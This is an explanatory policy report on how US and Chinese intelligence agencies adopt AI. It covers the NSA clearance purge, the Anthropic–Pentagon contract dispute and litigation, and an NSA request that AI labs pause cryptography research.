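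There is plenty of evidence that the Americans have been slow to adopt new technology, but almost none that the Chinese are faster. According to Ratcliffe's figures, the CIA used to wait up to 33 months for new technology, but nobody has published the same figure for the Ministry of State Security. The public record of finished tools favours the Americans. The CIA had a working chatbot by January 2025 and counted more than 300 AI projects that year, while Haver could find only three likely Chinese purchases. That comparison is unfair to China because the CIA advertises its successes and the ministry mostly does not, but anyone who thinks China is ahead has to rely on the same lopsided record.

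Chinese specialists seem to worry that China is falling behind the United States. In May 2024 a PLA researcher published an analysis of how the US military was exploring generative AI, including a programme begun a year earlier for open-source intelligence. The New York Times reported that the ministry's main research institute has advised China to study American intelligence methods and "choose what works". Experts on each side can cite the other's projects as a reason to hurry without having to show that those projects succeeded.

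Whether a gap would matter depends on the task. The dossier system, if it works, endangers American officers in Beijing, and a better chatbot at CIA headquarters would not make them safer. American agencies are hardly competing with Geedge, because they may not lawfully profile the whole population to suppress dissent. The Ministry of State Security combines foreign work like the CIA's with domestic work like the FBI's, so some of its AI serves purposes that the CIA does not have.

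The fourth premise is most convincing when applied to analysis. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, has argued for urgency since before chatbots became popular. In a 2019 essay for Foreign Affairs, she and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued that the agencies had to adapt to new technology or fail. She has also called for a separate agency for open-source intelligence, because much valuable information is now public and the existing agencies prefer secrets. Much of this would hold even if every Chinese tool were useless. If public information grows faster than the number of analysts, an agency without good software will miss more of it each year.

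An example in the December 2023 article supports her. In 2022 a Canadian firm, TechInsights, revealed that China's leading chipmaker had developed a seven-nanometre chip. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, said the advance surprised the US government. A US official disputed this, saying the agencies had already judged the company capable of it. But another senior official admitted that analysts were overlooking valuable unclassified material from China. AI could help them read more of it, but the agencies would also have to start taking such material seriously.

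### China's own obstacles

The ministry's smuggling effort suggests that chips are scarce as well as important. Recorded Future (2025) judged that China's semiconductor industry was unlikely to meet the rapidly growing demand for AI chips, and that Chinese regulation probably slowed innovation by teams that wanted to release products.

Despite the shortage, restricted Nvidia chips have still ended up in China. In *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is a huge amount of computing, and an intelligence service with a minister's backing might well get some of it. Washington has also allowed sales of some more advanced chips to vetted Chinese customers. Beijing blocked the first large orders, according to Benson and Goldstein, to speed up domestic production and gain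 bargaining power. So although the chip shortage probably held Geedge back in 2024, it may not hold back the Ministry of State Security in 2027.

Even if chips were plentiful, the PLA would face other obstacles. Its researchers complain that they have too little suitable text to train models for defence intelligence, partly because it is hard to use state secrets for training. Some wrote in June 2024 that existing language models invented too much to be used directly for open-source intelligence. Others warned that the models' limits could have catastrophic consequences in command systems. American analysts also have trouble with invented answers, and any agency that wants to train a model on secrets has to decide who may then use it.

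Ideology is a more distinctively Chinese problem. Researchers at a police university warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. A model that follows the party line would address that concern, but Haver points out that it could also make the analysis less objective. If an officer asked such a model whether people in Taiwan would welcome unification, the safest answer for its developers might be dangerous for a general who relied on it.

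*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND report (Mei, 2026), finds that the Chinese Communist Party's growing reliance on AI in policing may create new vulnerabilities while removing old ones. Because the report covers internal security, it is more relevant to Geedge's customers than to spies abroad.

American fears can also go beyond the evidence. In November 2026, reports that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to calls for tougher measures. China denied the allegations, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised. *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that an attempted intelligence operation does not prove that anyone stole technology or that export controls failed. Chinese patents and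 contractors' sales pitches should be judged by the same standard.

Haste also poses a more direct danger to the agencies. Haver warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to fill public sources with convincing fakes to fool Western analysts. PLA writers fear that their own rivals will do the same to them. If an American agency rushed out a tool to summarise Chinese technical papers without a way to spot forgeries, it would mislead its analysts faster than if they read the papers themselves.

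## Who decides how the agencies may use AI

An agency needs experts to test AI and companies to supply it if it wants to adopt the technology quickly without being deceived by forgeries. In August 2025 the Trump administration dismissed one of the NSA's leading AI experts, and the agency's acting director objected. Six months later the administration tried to cut the government off from Anthropic, whose models the CIA was using. CIA officials hoped for a settlement with the company.

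### The removal of Vinh Nguyen

On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that 37 current and former officials had lost their security clearances. She said she was acting on Trump's orders. Barnes and Haberman reported in The New York Times that at least three of the 37 were serving senior officials, who lost their jobs too.

One of the three was Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist. The agency recruited him when he was 17 and later made him its first chief responsible AI officer, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' profile *Vinh Nguyen*. He was in charge of developing AI to better intercept foreign communications and also worked on quantum computing, which might one day break current encryption. Nguyen said in the Council's interview *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy* that his responsible-AI job was to speed up adoption so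 that the NSA could compete with China, while keeping the technology legal, secure and accountable to Congress and the White House.

The day after Gabbard's announcement, the Times reported that Lieutenant General William Hartman, the NSA's acting director, had tried to save Nguyen. Hartman asked to see the evidence against him and Gabbard refused, according to Newsmax's summary of the article, *NSA boss tried to save scientist from clearance purge* (2025). Barnes's byline is confirmed on the first Times article, with Maggie Haberman's, but not on this second one. Neither Newsmax nor The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Ignored Plea From Acting NSA Director to Not 'Purge' Top Mind* named a reporter.

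Gabbard's memo accused the officials, as a group, of politicising intelligence, failing to protect secrets and breaking the professional standards of analysis. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) pointed out in a letter to her that the memo alleged "some or all" of this conduct, so a reader cannot tell which accusations apply to Nguyen. The Times found no evidence that he had mishandled secrets, made poor judgements or politicised his work.

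His role in 2016 is the more likely explanation. Nguyen was then the senior cyber analyst on the National Intelligence Council, which advises the director of national intelligence, and the agencies were assessing Russia's interference in the election. An analyst later complained about his boss on the council, whom news reports identified as Nguyen. According to Newsmax, the analyst said his boss had told him to stop investigating an alleged secret link between Trump and a Russian bank after he found little evidence for it. He also said his boss had pressed him to endorse a judgement about Russia's aims. emptywheel's *Quantum Leaps* (2025), a blog post scathing about Gabbard, argues that this pressure came after the agencies had finished their assessment and so could not have changed it.

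Pressuring an analyst is a serious allegation, and Gabbard could have shown Hartman the evidence for it. The Democrats also asked her for that evidence, and whether she had consulted the heads of the agencies concerned. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had lost his own clearance, called the revocations unlawful in the Associated Press's *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 current and former government officials* (2025). Lawful or not, they took effect at once. Nobody can work on the NSA's secret systems without a clearance, so the official who controls clearances can overrule the agency's director on who builds its AI.

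Former officials told Barnes and Haberman that the loss of Nguyen's expertise could set back key technologies. This is plausible, but former colleagues tend to be generous, and nobody outside the NSA can measure the effect. Nguyen became a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and founded an advisory firm. He is also a senior technical adviser to Anthropic. In his interview with the Council, he said the government has "very limited authority and influence" over many technology decisions, which private companies mostly make.

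### Two limits and a deadline

The Pentagon tried to assert that authority over Anthropic in February 2026. Frenkel, Metz and Barnes reconstructed the negotiations in *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, based on interviews with a dozen people in several companies and government agencies. In the article, which The San Juan Daily Star reprinted, they disclose that the Times is suing OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, over copyright.

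Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all joined a Pentagon pilot programme in 2025, but only Anthropic had put its models on classified systems. It was negotiating a $200 million contract and wanted to forbid the use of Claude, its main family of models, for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that operate with no human involved.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet good enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible in surveillance, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable, as The Atlantic reported and The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* recounts. Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but make the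 surveillance problem worse.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In the talks this became a demand for "all lawful uses", which would make the law the only contractual limit on what the customer does. On February 24 he gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally uses for foreign companies it considers a national security threat. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to work with the government, but later dropped the idea.

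By Friday afternoon the two sides disagreed on only a few words, according to people from both. At 3:47 p.m. Trump published an order for all agencies to stop working with Anthropic within six months, but the talks went on. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked to speak to Amodei and learned he was in a meeting. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced the label, which no American company had ever received.

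Michael could be impatient because he had a framework for a deal with OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had called him the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept the right to build technical guardrails that follow its own safety principles. It also planned to run its models only in the cloud, and argued that this ruled out autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. Anthropic had considered and rejected a cloud-only arrangement because a drone can take instructions from a distant data centre.

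Altman had shared Anthropic's concerns. According to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), he told the Pentagon that OpenAI did not want its technology used for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons, and he advised against the label. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). OpenAI's approach could still prove weaker than a contractual ban. If a guardrail stopped a model from answering, the Pentagon could object that the request was lawful, and the published accounts do not explain who would win.

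### Data the government can buy

The last disagreement was about intelligence. On the Friday afternoon, Michael said that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. The Atlantic's longer list, as The Decoder relays it, includes searches, questions to chatbots and credit card transactions. Frenkel and her colleagues attribute the request to people briefed on the negotiations. They do not report what the Pentagon wanted to do with the data, so the request is not evidence of an existing programme.

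Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its models on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law that governs interception for foreign intelligence. But it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use them on commercial data bought from brokers. FISA provides a special court and rules for handling Americans' communications. Far fewer restrictions apply to data from brokers, even though an intercepted message is usually more private than a record of which websites someone visited.

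The agencies' reading of the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, allows them to buy such data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. The police in that case had compelled the company to hand over the records. Government lawyers have argued that buying data is different because a broker sells it willingly and an advertiser could buy it too.

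Critics object that the result for the person is much the same. Suppose a broker sells a phone's location records with no name attached. The phone is at one address every night and at one office every weekday, which is usually enough to identify its owner. The records also place it at a mosque on Fridays, at a cancer clinic twice a month, and at a protest one evening. No single record is secret, but together they reveal the owner's religion, health and politics.

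AI lets agencies build such profiles on a much larger scale. If an analyst needed two hours for each one, a million would take 1,000 analysts a full year, and no agency would use its staff that way. A model could do the work for the price of computing. The shortage of analysts used to protect most people's privacy, and no law automatically replaces that protection. Biden's framework, still formally in force that February, banned tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, but an agency could give many other reasons for building a profile.

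There is a reasonable case for using the data. It could help find a foreign spy's contacts, and American restraint would not keep it private, because China's services can buy much of it too. But the same profile is more dangerous to an American when her own government holds it, because a foreign service cannot arrest her at home or put her on a watch list.

### A contractor's veto or a supplier's terms

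The Pentagon argued that no private contractor could decide how the military would lawfully use its tools. The principle is appealing because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Amodei. A company that could withdraw its model during an operation would also be a dangerous supplier. Hegseth put this more crudely, saying that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

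Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand. He wrote that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably. Anthropic was proposing terms before signing a contract, which did not require claiming a right to govern the military. The Pentagon was free to refuse and buy from someone else, and it did so within hours.

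The Pentagon's case is also weaker for secret surveillance than for weapons. The government's own lawyers usually interpret the law first, and people who don't know that an agency has profiled them cannot sue. An "all lawful uses" clause would therefore often leave the decision to the officials who want to use the data, rather than to Congress and the courts. It would be better for Congress to settle the matter with a law on bulk purchases than to leave it to a contract, but until it does, a supplier's terms may be the only specific limit.

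Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, was sceptical of both companies. According to The Decoder, she noted that Anthropic's demands largely matched existing rules, since a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons. She thought the Pentagon forced the confrontation partly to avoid setting a precedent for later negotiations. She added that Amodei had not ruled out fully autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI's promise about not "directing" them might still allow its models to be part of one. Her argument about existing rules works well for weapons but less well for bulk data, where Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about an actual use that existing law did not forbid.

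Frenkel and her colleagues attribute the breakdown to weeks of frustration between men who disliked one another. Michael publicly called Amodei a liar with "a God-complex". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a struggle based partly on "extreme hypotheticals and games of telephone", but it also mentioned a real incident, the use of Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

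Officials at the CIA and other intelligence agencies privately urged both sides to make a deal, and some still hoped for one after the deadline. They wanted a deal because Claude was already on classified systems and a replacement would need testing and approval. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) predicted in late March that government hackers would fight to keep Claude if it stayed ahead of its rivals. The CIA's deputy director wanted several suppliers, but Anthropic could still be one of them.

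### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth made the label official on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws, and the two courts disagreed from the start.

In late March the San Francisco judge temporarily blocked the government-wide ban. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined to suspend the label, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Together, according to MeriTalk, the rulings meant that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while other agencies could keep using Claude. Military contractors could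 use it too, but not in their work for the Pentagon.

The final rulings also conflicted. In late August the San Francisco judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which still applies to the military. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

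Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

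The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon's removal order does not cover it. The agency was using Claude when Frenkel, Metz and Barnes wrote their article, but it is unclear whether it still does. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had called Anthropic a security risk, yet the Financial Times reported that Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA with the company's Mythos model. That work may have fallen within the 180 days, or the NSA may have an exemption.

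### The NSA asks for a pause

The NSA's dependence on AI companies became more obvious in December 2026. On December 3, the Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics of codes. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. Barnes's byline on the Times article is unconfirmed, so this report does not credit him with it.

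VandeHei's Axios column *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) gives a fuller account. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and a government AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

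The NSA therefore learned from the companies themselves that their research threatened the codes it protects. It could ask them to stop, which is much weaker than ordering them to. The AI Security Center has the same limitation, since its partnerships depend on willing companies. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings, but they announced no pause.

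The agency may have more power than this suggests. interstice (2026) reposted VandeHei's column on the forum LessWrong and highlighted its claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some of the most advanced models. The column does not name the models. Axios likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the headline of Wheatley (2026), *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, the NSA is also considering tighter restrictions. After what happened to Anthropic in February, a company that sells to the government might well hesitate to refuse even an informal request.

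The NSA's two jobs also give it mixed motives. It has good reason to keep China from learning about a new weakness, but it might also want to exploit that weakness. A pause would serve both purposes. The companies' customers need to know which codes to replace, and they would have to trust the NSA to tell them in time.
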